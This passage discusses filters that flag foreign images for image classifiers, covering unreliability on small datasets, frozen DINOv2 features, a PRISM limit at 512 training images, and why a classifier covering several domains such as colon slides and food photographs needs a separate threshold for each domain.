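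Every option is less reliable on small datasets. The evidence is hard to interpret because the three smallest of the eight datasets, Rock, Yoga and Garbage, also contain varied pictures. A frozen network is the safest starting point because it doesn't have to learn features from so few images, and frozen DINOv2 detected foreign images well on all three. The filter's threshold needs more care, and a lower percentile may be worth the additional false alarms. PRISM's default settings can't work with 512 or fewer training images, because 512 directions would then account for all the variation and leave no remainder.

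A classifier that covers several domains needs a separate threshold for each. The filter's typical thresholds were 0.47 for colon slides and 1.08 for food photographs. If one classifier handled both in equal numbers, a shared threshold at the 99th percentile would fall close to the food value. A foreign image at a distance of 0.6 from the colon slides would then pass, although a filter for colon slides alone would reject it. The developer can group the training images by domain, set a threshold for each group, and judge each new image by the threshold of the group that contains its nearest neighbours. The same approach might help with Rock, if close-ups and landscapes form separate groups and each has enough images to set a threshold.
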